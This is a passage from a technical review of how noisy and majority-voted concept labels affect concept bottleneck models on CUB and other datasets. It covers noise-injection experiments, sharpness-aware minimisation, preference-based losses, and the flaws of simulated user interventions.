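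Jeon, Lee and colleagues tested label-free CBMs in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025). These models get their concepts from a language model and their scores from a general image-and-text model, without human concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues cite the study's finding that concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted. Concept scores can evidently be insensitive to the relevant region even without majority-vote concept labels.

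It is still unknown how much the vote contributes to the CEM's insensitivity on CUB, but it would be easy to find out. Saralajew and colleagues trained CEMs on both label sets but published occlusion results only for those trained on class labels. Running the same test on the CEMs trained on image labels would keep the architecture, cropping and score scale fixed. If blurring the wing then lowered wing scores much more than blurring another part did, the labels would be the main cause.

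## Experiments that add errors to the concept labels

No one has a perfect set of concept labels for CUB, so researchers can't directly measure how much its existing errors harm a model. They can, however, add more errors at a known rate and measure the effect. Park and colleagues did this on CUB and AwA2 by flipping each training concept label independently, from "present" to "absent" or the reverse, with a probability between 0 and 40%. They trained a new CBM at each level. Their main experiments used independent training, with InceptionV3, a standard image network, as the concept predictor and a single linear layer as the class predictor. The figures below are averages over three runs.

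| Labels flipped | CUB, concept accuracy | CUB, task accuracy | AwA2, concept accuracy | AwA2, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

On CUB, task accuracy falls far more than concept accuracy, which drops by 11 points. Marking every concept "absent" would give a concept accuracy of about 80%, so the model with 40% noise has lost most of its advantage over a constant answer. The concept alignment score, which measures how well the network's internal representations group images by their true concepts, falls from 84.3% to 58.4%.

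The added errors affect AwA2 much less than CUB until the last step, probably in part because AwA2 has more images per class. It has about 750 per kind of animal, while CUB has only about 60 per species, half of them for training. More images help a network average out random errors.

Park and colleagues also tested errors in the class labels by giving some training photographs the name of a randomly chosen wrong species. This did little damage, and concept noise alone was almost as harmful as both kinds together. They suggest that a single linear layer has too little capacity to fit the wrong species names. A simpler reason also applies in independent training, where the concept predictor never uses the species names and so can't be affected by errors in them. Even at 40% noise, the class predictor is trained on the right name for 60% of a species' photographs, while each of the 199 wrong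 names appears on only about 0.2%, so the right name is still easy to learn.

### The effect of the training method

The collapse to 4.0% depends on how the two stages are trained. Other training methods gave very different results on CUB.

| Training | Concept accuracy, 30% flipped | Task accuracy, 30% flipped | Concept accuracy, 40% flipped | Task accuracy, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.1% | 23.3% | 85.4% | 4.0% |
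| Sequential | 89.1% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 6.1% |
| Joint | 67.6% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

Under independent training, the class predictor learns from the flipped labels. If about 20% of CUB's labels are initially "present", 40% noise raises that to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44%, or about 49 of the 112 concepts. At test time, the class predictor instead receives the concept predictor's output, which is very different from the flipped labels. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the class predictor on the concept predictor's output, which doubles task accuracy at 30% noise but hardly improves it at 40%.

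The joint model has much lower concept accuracy and much higher task accuracy than the other two models. With 40% noise, it predicts only 57% of the concepts correctly, which is worse than always predicting "absent", but it still identifies the right species half the time. The class loss must be training the network to put species information into its concept scores whether or not the scores match their names. This effect, called leakage, makes the joint model look like the most robust of the three when only task accuracy is considered.

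### Which labels counted as clean

Applying these results to class-level concept labels requires knowing which labels Park and colleagues flipped. They say they followed Koh and colleagues in using 112 attributes, but they do not mention the majority vote or state which labels they used for scoring. Both points are fairly clear from their numbers.

Without added noise, the models' concept accuracy is 96.5%. Koh and colleagues reported 96.6% for independent training on class labels, whereas the models trained on image labels in earlier sections scored between 80% and 86%. The intervention results also suggest that these models were trained on class labels. When the researchers corrected every concept in the model trained without added noise, it identified 99.8% of the birds correctly. That is possible if each species has its own fixed concept vector, but the best classifier that Saralajew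 and colleagues trained on the annotators' image labels reached only 37.5%.

The "clean" condition in the noise experiments was almost certainly the majority-voted set. An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers trained a CBM on the image labels of 25 CUB species, without majority voting. Correcting every concept raised the model's task accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. This was a single run, but 25 species should be easier to tell apart than 200.

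The test labels were not flipped. At 40% noise, the independent CBM scored 85.4%, whereas a model that predicted every original label correctly would have scored only 60% on flipped test labels.

So the column headed 0% starts from labels that disagree with CUB's annotators on about 18% of pairs. Flipping a fifth of them raises the disagreement to

0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.2 ≈ 31%.

Some flips correct a wrong label. If a photograph of a black tern with white underparts has the class-level label "black underparts", a 20% flip rate corrects the label one time in five. Learning from the corrected label then lowers the model's accuracy, because every black tern in the test set still has the label "black underparts".

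### Independent flips and repeated errors

A researcher could undo most independent flips by taking a new majority vote within each species, just as the original vote overrides careless annotators. The table compares such a vote with the concept predictors that Park and colleagues trained. The vote column is this report's own calculation and assumes 30 photographs per species, 20% of labels "present", and ties counted as "absent".

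| Labels flipped | Original labels recovered by a new vote | Concept accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 91.6% |
| 30% | about 99% | 89.1% |
| 40% | about 89% | 85.4% |

A majority vote within each species would therefore remove nearly all the added errors up to 30% noise. According to the theory section, flipping labels independently with a probability below one half doesn't change the best yes-or-no decision. The table shows how far a real network falls short of this. The theory assumes unlimited data, but with about 30 photographs per species, a large network can memorise individual labels instead of averaging them.

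The CEM's concept accuracies at the four noise levels are 87.6%, 79.2%, 69.8% and 60.0%, about what we would expect if it had memorised the training labels. A model that found the most similar training photograph of the right species and copied its labels would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%.

Another majority vote can't correct a wrong class-level concept label, because the first vote produced the label and all 30 photographs of the class now have it. In the case of the pale black tern, all 30 votes would be for "black underparts". Averaging over these labels makes a network more confident in the error.

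Repeated errors also affect task accuracy differently from random ones. Park and colleagues happened to test this when they had ChatGPT label the CUB concepts for each species, producing another set of class-level labels. They report that these labels agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. This can't be the plain share of matching species-concept pairs, since labelling every concept "absent" would match about 80%. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% task accuracy, 5.8 points below the 74.3% reached with the usual labels. Randomly flipping one label in ten lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

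ChatGPT's mistakes lower task accuracy so little because they are the same for every photograph of a species. If all groove-billed anis get the same wrong leg colour, the wrong colour identifies an ani as well as the right one would. The class predictor needs a consistent code for each species, whether or not the code describes the bird correctly. Independent flips destroy this consistency, so the fall from 74.3% to 50.3% at 20% noise does not estimate the effect of CUB's existing 18% mismatch, even though the two rates are similar. The mismatch within class labels probably lowers task accuracy very little. It does make the concepts less accurate for unusual birds, but these experiments could not detect this because their test labels contain the same errors.

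Park and colleagues also tried more structured noise. In one version, they flipped labels only within groups such as wing colour, which resembles an annotator confusing grey with brown. In another, a flipped concept also disturbed the next one on the list. The results were broadly similar to those for independent flips, with slightly larger falls in concept accuracy at 40% noise. In a third version, Park and colleagues corrupted a photograph's concepts only if its species name was wrong. None of these versions gives every photograph of a species the same wrong label.

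### Susceptible concepts

Although every label had the same chance of flipping, the damage was uneven. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all 112 concepts:

S = {cᵢ : accuracy without noise − accuracy with noise > mean fall}.

About 23% of concepts fall in the susceptible group. At 20% noise, their accuracy is 66.5%, compared with 99.0% for the rest. At 40% noise, it is 39.6%, compared with 98.6%. Nearly all the loss in concept accuracy is therefore in the susceptible group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips, the group contained similar concepts.

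They suggest that these concepts are semantically ambiguous, but the figure of 39.6% points to another explanation. Over the whole test set, always giving the more common answer for a yes-or-no concept is right at least half the time, so a model would have to do very badly to score below 40%. Low scores are much easier to get within one species, where the class label never varies and a model that usually gets it wrong scores near zero. The researchers introduced susceptibility with a single species, Le Conte's sparrow, and later picked the most susceptible concepts separately for each species, so the susceptible concepts may largely be the ones present in the species in question. The proportions are about right, since 23% of concepts are susceptible and an estimated 20% of labels are "present". A model that leans towards "absent" as noise increases would miss many of the present concepts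 and stay almost perfect on the others, which matches the reported accuracies.

Noise pushes a model towards "absent" most strongly for rare concepts. Take a concept that is present in 10 of the 200 species, or 5% of photographs. After 40% of labels flip, the share marked "present" is

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 41%,

and only 3 of those 41 points come from birds that have the concept. About 93% of the "present" labels are false. For a concept that half the birds have, 40% of them are false. Park and colleagues observe this levelling in their data, where most concepts occur about 2,000 times at 40% noise however rare they were before. They argue that it makes rare but informative concepts harder to learn.

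The small number of photographs per species makes this worse. At 40% noise, a species that has the concept is labeled "present" in about 60% of its photographs, and one that lacks it in about 40%. With 30 photographs per species, chance moves these percentages by about 9 points either way, so many species end up near 50%. When the network's prediction is uncertain, it will then follow the more common label overall, which for a rare concept is "absent".

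The susceptible concepts also matter most for predicting the species. Park and colleagues ranked concepts by the size of their weights in the linear class predictor and found that in 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all susceptible. These weights kept roughly the same order at 20% noise, but at 40% they shrank and irrelevant concepts gained large weights.

The example concepts "orange upper tail" and "blue upperparts" are not on the standard list of 112, which has no orange concepts and has blue ones only for the forehead and crown. Either the experiments used a different list or some names are attached to the wrong concepts. The accuracies would be the same in both cases.

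### Correcting concepts after noisy training

Park and colleagues then tested whether interventions could restore the models' accuracy. Correcting every concept gave a task accuracy of 99.8% without added noise, and 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1% with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% added noise, respectively.

When every concept is correct, any remaining error comes from the class predictor, so these figures separate the effects of noise on the CBM's two stages. At 30% noise, the class predictor correctly classifies 89.4% of birds from correct concepts but only 23.3% from predicted ones. It has therefore learned the species fairly well, and poor concept predictions cause most of the drop in accuracy. At 40% noise, the class predictor is also badly damaged. Even if a user corrected all 112 concepts, the model would be less accurate than one trained without added noise and given no corrections.

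Noise also made the models less tolerant of a user's mistakes. When the researchers set a few concepts to wrong values, the model trained without added noise lost little accuracy, while the others lost much more.

Few users would correct 112 concepts, so the order of correction matters. The researchers found that correcting the most susceptible concepts first worked very well. At 20% or 30% noise, a single correction could add around 10 points. But identifying those concepts requires a second model trained on clean labels, which someone with noisy data does not have. As a substitute they used the entropy of each prediction,

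H(ĉ) = −ĉ log ĉ − (1 − ĉ) log(1 − ĉ),

which is highest at ĉ = 0.5, where the model is least certain. Among susceptible concepts, those with higher entropy tended to lose more accuracy to noise. Among the others there was no clear relationship.

| Labels flipped | No corrections | Ten random corrections | Ten most uncertain | Ten most uncertain, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
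| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The last column adds sharpness-aware minimisation, described below. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first is clearly better than choosing at random, but the model still performs poorly at 40% noise. The researchers also offer a proof that entropy picks out the concepts most worth correcting. The proof assumes that all concepts have about the same weight in the class predictor, which fits poorly with their finding that the most influential concepts are the susceptible ones.

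This method is slow to reach errors that come from class-level labels. A model that recognises a black tern will predict black underparts with high confidence, even if that particular bird is pale underneath, so the wrong concept has low entropy and comes late in the queue.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The other remedy that Park and colleagues tested changes the training. Ordinary training looks for network weights w with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours have a low loss as well:

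min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + ε).

At each step, SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point, and updates the weights with that gradient. Solutions that depend on finely tuned weights, such as those that memorise individual wrong labels, tend to have a high loss at nearby weights, so SAM avoids them. The researchers show that in a simplified two-layer linear network, SAM acts like a penalty on large internal activations and large final weights.

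On CUB, SAM raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. Overall concept accuracy rose by less than a point, but accuracy on the susceptible concepts rose by about four. Task accuracy also rose without added noise, from 74.3% to 79.0%. That 4.7-point gain is close to the largest at any noise level (5.2 points at 30%). SAM is therefore a better way to train these models in general, and the CUB results give little evidence that it protects specifically against noise. The AwA2 results are stronger evidence of such protection, since the gain grew from 1.3 points without noise to 4.7 at 40%.

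SAM did better than two standard methods for noisy labels in most comparisons. At 30% noise, however, one of these methods, symmetric cross-entropy, had a task accuracy of 27.0%, compared with 26.6% for SAM. SAM also helped little with the CEM's susceptible concepts, where the gains were at most 0.2 points at 20% and 40% noise.

### Training on preferences instead of correct answers

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* proposes a new loss, concept preference optimisation (CPO). It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Cross-entropy treats the recorded label as correct. CPO assumes only that the recorded label c is better than a label c′ drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The loss is the average of

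−log σ( log[π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − log[π(c′|x) / π₀(c′|x)] ),

where π(c|x) is the probability that the model gives to label c for image x, π₀ is a prior, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments the prior is uniform and cancels out.

For a single concept, let π be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If the sampled label matches the recorded one, the difference in the formula's brackets is zero and the model does not change. If they differ, which happens with probability 1 − π, the loss is −log π, the same as cross-entropy. The average size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw score is therefore 1 − π under cross-entropy and (1 − π)² under CPO.

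| Probability the model gives to the recorded label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The researchers prove that wrong labels shift the gradient less under CPO than under cross-entropy. The proof relies on CPO's gradients being smaller. Smaller gradients can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying cross-entropy by one half would also shrink its gradients without changing the best solution. CPO also doesn't ignore labels to which the model assigns a low probability. In the bottom row, a label with a predicted probability of only 10% still has 90% of its usual influence.

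The difference is greatest in the top row. Once a model has partly learned a wrong label, cross-entropy keeps increasing its confidence in that label, while CPO nearly stops doing so. CPO should therefore discourage memorising, which is the main danger with a few noisy labels per species.

One can also work out what CPO converges to with unlimited data, by an original calculation from the same gradient. If a share r of similar images have the label "present", the pulls in the two directions balance when r(1 − ĉ)² = (1 − r)ĉ², so

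ĉ / (1 − ĉ) = √( r / (1 − r) ).

CPO's score is always between 0.5 and r. If the species is 95% certain from the image and its class label is "black underparts", cross-entropy gives a pale tern a score of 0.95 for that concept, and CPO gives it 0.81. CPO's prediction is less confident but still wrong, because r depends only on the species.

The paper tested CPO with joint CBMs and with CEMs. With random flips of 10% to 40% on CUB, AwA2 and the face dataset CelebA, CBMs trained with CPO lost the least task accuracy and became more accurate than CEMs trained with cross-entropy. Interventions also remained effective, except at 40% noise, where they became much less effective. A more realistic test on CUB varied the flip rate with the annotator's certainty, from 10% for a definite judgement to 40% for a concept the annotator could not observe. Since about 55% of CUB's labels are definite, the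 average rate must have been between 15% and 24%.

| | Cross-entropy, no added noise | CPO, no added noise | Cross-entropy, with noise | CPO, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, task accuracy | 75.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| CBM, concept AUC | 93.7% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| CEM, task accuracy | 80.0% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| CEM, concept AUC | 94.6% | 93.1% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

For the CBM, CPO's lead in task accuracy grows only from 4.7 points without noise to 6.0 points with it. The CEM results are better evidence of robustness, since the lead grows from 0.7 to 5.3 points, though the cross-entropy result varied by about 5 points between runs.

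The paper acknowledges that images in CUB and AwA2 may not match their concept labels. The experiments use the concept labels of Koh and colleagues, so a higher AUC means closer agreement with the species' typical concepts. CPO's gains without added noise therefore can't show that it repairs the existing errors.

One illustration in the paper does concern what is visible. For a photograph of a bird with white underparts, a cross-entropy CBM gave "white underparts" a score of 1.00, and a CPO model gave it 0.71. When the researchers covered the underparts, the scores fell to 0.01 and 0.53. CPO's score is more sensible for a hidden part, although this is a single photograph.

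### Synthetic data with known concepts

Experiments on CUB start from labels of unknown quality. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, which they list as having noisy, missing and subjective concept labels. They generate their data instead. One of their two benchmarks consists of drawings of robots that are either "Glorps" or "Drents", depending on features such as the shape of the head or feet. The program draws each robot from a list of features, so every concept label is known to be correct unless the researcher deliberately adds errors.

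To vary label quality, the benchmark can remove concept labels at random, or remove "present" labels three times as often as "absent" ones. It can also lower the image resolution until some concepts are impossible to see, or replace the true labels with labels from CLIP, a general image-and-text model. With the true labels for 12 concepts, correcting every concept raised the CBM's task accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%. With CLIP's labels, the same correction lowered it from 71.9% to 53.6%, because the class predictor had come to depend on extra information in the raw concept scores, which any correction removes. Part of the difference may come from the model, because the researchers used a label-free CBM with CLIP's labels and a standard one with the true labels.

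Another of the researchers' comparisons shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to how much corrections will help. They had a simulated expert and a language model correct the robots' concepts, and each was right about 80% of the time. The expert's errors were spread evenly over all concepts. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, which it answered no better than chance. That concept was also the one that most often needed correcting. Across two correctly labelled concept lists, including the one with 12 concepts, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved 11%. Swapping only the two sources' answers about knees reversed the results.

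In the second benchmark, a model checks whether completed sudoku boards are valid. The noise experiment flips the class label ("valid" or "invalid") instead of the concept labels. At 30% noise, a CBM that had to learn the rule lost about 5 points of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost about 20. This agrees with the finding on CUB that CBMs tolerate errors in the class labels far better than errors in the concept labels.

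*Measuring What Matters* does not include concept labels flipped at graded rates or labels set by a vote within each class in its main comparisons. A researcher could fill part of this gap with a simple experiment on CUB, flipping 20% of the entries in the table of 200 species and 112 concepts and then copying each species' altered row to all its photographs. If the argument about repeated errors is right, task accuracy should stay near 74%. A model that matched the altered labels as well as current models match the original ones would agree with the original labels on 0.965 × 0.8 + 0.035 × 0.2 ≈ 78% of photograph-concept pairs.

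Experiments on the robot pictures could go further, because the true concepts of each picture are known. A researcher could divide the robots into many types whose members differ in some concepts, give every robot the majority label of its type for each concept, and score the trained model only on the robots whose true concepts differ from those labels.

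## Experiments in which a user corrects the concepts

Researchers usually test interventions on CUB with a program that simulates a user looking at the photograph and fixing the concept predictions. The program takes the corrected values from the class-level concept labels. When the photograph shows a black tern with white underparts, the program sets the underparts color to black, and researchers count this as a correction.

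### How the simulation works

A typical run has five steps.

1. The CBM predicts the 112 concepts for a test photograph.
2. The program picks a group of related concepts at random, such as the wing colours.
3. It looks up the true species and replaces the predictions in that group with the species' class labels.
4. The class predictor computes the species again.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other groups, and the researchers plot task accuracy against the number of groups corrected.

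Koh and colleagues expected interventions to help most where people can identify the concepts more easily than the class. For example, many people can name the colour of a wing without knowing the exact species. In step 3, the program instead starts from the species and derives the wing colour.

Corrections greatly improved the independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues, although the gain was large only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The independent model improved most, probably because its class predictor had learned from the same class-level labels that the program supplies. The joint model did not improve. Koh and colleagues suspected that the cause was their method of overwriting raw scores with percentiles, so they trained another joint model whose class predictor takes probabilities between 0 and 1. Corrections worked better on that model, but its error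 before correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the first joint model.

Koh and colleagues warned that these results are optimistic, partly because the simulation assumes that all birds of a species have the same concept values. That assumption affects both the size of the gain and which answers count as correct.

Shin and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same kind of network and measured how many corrections it takes to halve the task error. Correcting single concepts took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the program started with the concepts about which the model was least certain. When the program corrected whole groups, it needed 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or 7 if it started with the most uncertain. A group has four concepts on average, so correcting 7 groups means correcting about 28 concepts, which is more than 12, but a person who can settle a group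 with one answer would need to give only 7 answers.

Random correction is slow because most predictions already match the class labels. With a concept error of 3.4%, the average photograph has about four mismatches among its 112 concepts. Correcting 20 concepts at random would fix fewer than one of these on average, which fits Shin and colleagues' finding that 20 such corrections lowered the task error by less than 4 percentage points.

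They also tested a rule that first corrects the concept whose prediction is furthest from its label. It performed exceptionally well, but they point out that nobody could use it in practice because it requires knowing the labels in advance. The rule can also introduce errors when labels are assigned by class. If a model confidently and correctly predicts that a pale tern has no black underparts, but its class is labeled as having them, the rule selects that prediction early and replaces it with the false label.

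### Why correcting every concept removes every error

When Shin and colleagues corrected all the concepts, the task error on CUB fell to 0%. Park and colleagues similarly reached 99.8% task accuracy in their model without added noise. These results provide very little information about the concept predictor or how useful a person's corrections would be.

Let mₛ be the vector of class labels for species s. Under independent training, the class predictor f learns from pairs of the form (mₛ, s), and there are at most 200 different ones. If a test photograph shows species y and the program corrects every concept, the model outputs

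ŷ = f(m_y).

The photograph no longer appears in the formula, so one with no bird in it would get the same prediction if it had the same species label. The input m_y is also one of the 200 vectors on which f was trained, so the experiment measures only whether f has memorised them.

The simulated user therefore reveals the species through the concepts. This is the lookup solution again, but with the program doing the lookup. Partial corrections reveal part of the answer in the same way, since each corrected group rules out the species with different class labels for that group. Most of these corrections are also true of the bird in the photograph, so partial corrections still have some value as a test. But the resulting curve alone can't separate the benefit of accurate observation from the benefit of being told the species.

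A real person could give all the program's answers only by recognising the species first, and would then not need the model. For example, someone who sees a tern with white underparts and answers "black" must already know that it is a black tern and that most photographs of black terns show dark birds.

Correcting every concept had a much smaller effect on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease with concept labels for each image. Shin and colleagues used 22 concepts to predict whether the skin was benign or malignant. With every concept corrected, the error was still around 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect that the concept list omits information needed for the diagnosis. The result is less impressive than an error of 0%, but it is better evidence of the value of the corrections, because SkinCon labels describe the lesion in the picture and do not depend on the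 diagnosis.

### The black terns with white underparts

Shin and colleagues used the black tern to study how voting affects a minority within a class. When they trained the CBM on class-level labels, it tended to predict black underparts for the pale terns, which led it to the correct species. If it predicted the white underparts shown in the photograph, it could get the species wrong. Interventions lowered the task error on the pale birds only when they changed the prediction to black.

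An invented example with two concepts shows how this happens. Suppose the class predictor compares the black tern with one rival species using the score

4 × (black underparts) + 1 × (dark bill) − 2.5,

and converts the score z to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bird in the photograph is a black tern with white underparts and a dark bill.

| What happens | Black underparts | Dark bill | Score | Probability of black tern |
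|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the typical values for a black tern | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| A person truthfully corrects the underparts | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Another model predicts the white underparts correctly | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| The program "corrects" that model | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

In the first two rows, a person fixes a real mistake and the model's answer changes from correct to wrong. The simulation never includes this case, because the program counts the first row as having no mistakes. In the last two rows, the program replaces a true value with a false one, and the experiment records an improvement.

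The large weight on black underparts comes from the training labels. The class labels mark every black tern as having black underparts, so nothing in the training data limits how strongly their absence should count against the species. Suppose the class predictor had learned from image labels in which 70% of black terns and 5% of the rival species have black underparts. By Bayes' rule, with both species equally likely beforehand, black underparts would add ln(0.70 / 0.05) ≈ 2.6 to the score, and their absence would add ln(0.30 / 0.95) ≈ −1.2. If the dark bill still adds 1, the probability of a black tern is 0.97 for a dark bird and 0.46 for a pale one. The truthful correction would then leave the two species about equally likely, and other concepts could determine the prediction.

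A real class predictor weighs 112 concepts, so the remaining evidence may keep "black tern" in first place even after a truthful correction. However, the pale underside can change several concepts at once. The experiment is also small, because CUB has about 29 test photographs per species and at most 14 of them can show the minority plumage. The experiment shows that the problem occurs, but not how many species it affects or how much it lowers overall accuracy.

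### People in minority groups

Shin and colleagues argue that the same mechanism could treat people unfairly. They imagine a model that predicts a person's occupation from a photograph, with race among its concepts. If most of the physicians in the data are white, a majority vote labels every physician as white. The model could then classify an Asian physician correctly only by predicting that he is white. If a user corrected his race, the model would predict another occupation.

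This case is hypothetical. Shin and colleagues ran no experiment on photographs of people and concede that the example may be "somewhat exaggerated". The example depends on someone choosing a sensitive attribute as a concept, setting its labels by a vote within each class, and training a class predictor that gives that concept a large weight.

The tern experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism occurs in deployed systems. Image-level labels would reduce the problem but not remove it. If 60% of the physicians in a dataset are white, majority voting labels all of them as white. A class predictor trained on image-level labels would still learn from data in which 60% of physicians are white.

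### Setting hidden concepts to zero

A simulated user also needs a rule for parts that the photograph does not show. Koh and colleagues describe two different rules. In their main text, the program replaces a prediction only if the concept is visible, which suggests that it leaves hidden concepts unchanged. In their appendix, the program sets hidden concepts to 0, whatever the class label.

Shin and colleagues tested the second rule, which they call nullifying void concepts. They selected the CUB photographs for which the model had predicted all 112 concepts correctly, according to the class labels. Corrections should have no effect on these photographs, since there is nothing to correct. But the task error kept rising as the program corrected more concepts, and it ended at more than seven times its initial value. The initial error was probably low, because the model handles these photographs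 best, so this increase does not mean that the model ended up misclassifying most of them.

The zeros do harm because the class predictor has no way to represent "can't tell". For a tern floating on water, a 0 for "black leg" means that the bird doesn't have black legs, which is evidence against every black-legged species. If the tail is out of sight too, the bird loses its tail colour as well, and the resulting vector may not resemble any species in the training data. Class predictors trained on class labels can be sensitive to small changes of this kind. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept came with a 25% increase in task error on CUB. (Some of that increase may have another cause, since photographs with one wrong concept are often harder in other ways.)

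They recommend not using this rule when a part is hidden. Leaving the model's prediction unchanged is closer to what a real user would do and avoids the false zeros. But the prediction for a hidden leg is based on the rest of the bird, so the class predictor receives no independent evidence from the leg.

A class predictor trained on CUB's image labels might handle the zeros better, because annotators often recorded 0 for parts they couldn't see. The harm comes from training on class-level labels and then applying a rule based on visibility at test time. If Koh and colleagues followed the rule in their appendix, the false zeros would have made corrections look less useful than they could have been, though their simulation was optimistic in other respects.

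### The case for voting

Supporters of voting can point out that the image labels are noisy and that task accuracy is much higher with class-level labels. Shin and colleagues, who criticise voting, found that it also greatly improves performance when users correct concepts.

To find out why, the researchers generated artificial data in which they could control how much concepts vary within a class. The data had 100 classes and 100 concepts, and by default the classes came in pairs that differed in only two concepts. The researchers then reversed each example's concept values at random with probability d and generated the input from the altered values. The variation was therefore real, like black and white swans within the class "swan", not a labeling error. As d increased, task error rose both before and after correction, and corrections became less effective.

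An original calculation shows why even perfect corrections can't remove this error. Take an example from one of two paired classes, with d = 10%. The two concepts that distinguish the classes both keep their usual values in 81% of examples, so the class is clear. In 18%, one of them has changed and the evidence is evenly balanced. In the remaining 1%, both have changed and point to the wrong class. Guessing in the balanced cases gives an error rate of

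0.18 / 2 + 0.01 = 10%,

which is the same as d. No class predictor can do better on this pair, however carefully a person corrects the concepts.

If the researchers had set the values of these concepts by majority vote within each class, correcting all of them would have brought the error back to zero. The corrections would have described the example's class, so they would have given neither the user nor the model any new information about the example itself. The measured error would have fallen only because the simulated user knew the answer.

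Shin and colleagues also trained a CBM on CUB without voting, giving it a larger class predictor that could learn more complex rules. Corrections based on the image labels made the model worse. Choosing concepts at random or starting with the most uncertain did not lower the task error. Even the rule that looks up the labels first helped less than it did with voting, and the error began to rise after about 10 corrections.

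The figures that Saralajew and colleagues report suggest that the annotators' noise is a large part of why a CBM gets worse when users correct it. The drop is therefore a weaker argument for voting than it first appears, even though a CBM that gets worse with correction has lost its main advantage. Their CBM trained on image labels identified 58.2% of birds, compared with 37.5% for the best classifier that received the annotators' labels, so replacing all of the model's scores with those labels should reduce accuracy by about 20 points. The model's scores combine what it learned from many annotators, while each correction comes from just one. The scores may also contain species information that the correction removes.

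By contrast, correcting every concept greatly raised task accuracy when Skirzyński and colleagues used image labels for only 25 species. The two results are compatible because full correction helps whenever the supplied labels identify the class better than the model's own scores do. The annotators' labels were much better than that model's scores for 25 species, but the same kind of label has to distinguish many more similar birds when there are 200.

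If someone used class-level concept labels to correct all the concepts of a model trained on those labels, its task accuracy would rise to about 100%. If they used CUB's annotator labels instead, its accuracy would probably fall below 40%, since a class predictor that has seen only class-level labels is unlikely to predict the class from annotator labels better than a classifier trained on them. This is an estimate, not a published result, and annotators' mistakes would cause much of the drop. But crowdworkers looking at photographs are more like ordinary users than a program that knows the species is.

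Saralajew and colleagues describe another way a truthful correction can fail, though they did not test interventions. Suppose the score for "curved beak" depends on features elsewhere in the image that identify the species. In joint or sequential training, the class predictor learns to treat that score as evidence of the species. If a person then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value has a different meaning from the one the class predictor learned.

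They also measured how closely a CEM's concept predictions follow the class labels. After rounding, the predictions for a photograph differed from the nearest species' vector in only about four of the 112 concepts, while an annotator's labels differ from those of the bird's own species in about 20. A class predictor that usually receives near-copies of the species vectors gets little training on the kind of description a person would give.

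Results on the knee x-rays, which keep their individual labels, suggest that corrections can work without voting when the labels are better. Koh and colleagues reduced the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 by correcting just two of the ten concepts. Radiologists use these concepts directly to assess the grade, so they are more informative than bird colours recorded by crowdworkers. However, in a joint model that gave the concept loss very little weight, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's scores no longer matched the named concepts.

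The first argument for voting is sound as a criticism of CUB's image labels. The second is weaker, because accuracy rises after corrections partly because the user knows the species. For a fairer comparison, bird experts could relabel 30 test photographs from each of 20 species with varied plumage, and researchers could use these labels to correct models trained on each label set. Shin and colleagues calculate from CUB's records that annotation took about 0.7 seconds per concept. At that speed, labelling the 600 photographs would take about 13 hours, although careful experts would need longer.

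### Recent studies with image labels or real users

Many researchers still simulate the user. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests its models on CUB, replaces predicted concepts with "ground-truth" values one group at a time. Accuracy rises steadily as more groups are corrected, and the paper presents this as showing that the models actually use accurate concept information. If the ground truth is the usual class-level labels, a steady rise is weak evidence for that claim, because each corrected group also reveals something about the species.

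*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrects CUB predictions with a separate set of concept labels for each image. The method increases the score of every concept labelled as present and then recomputes the class. The researchers also shuffled which label went with which concept, keeping the number of corrections per image the same, to check that the improvement depends on which concepts the method changes.

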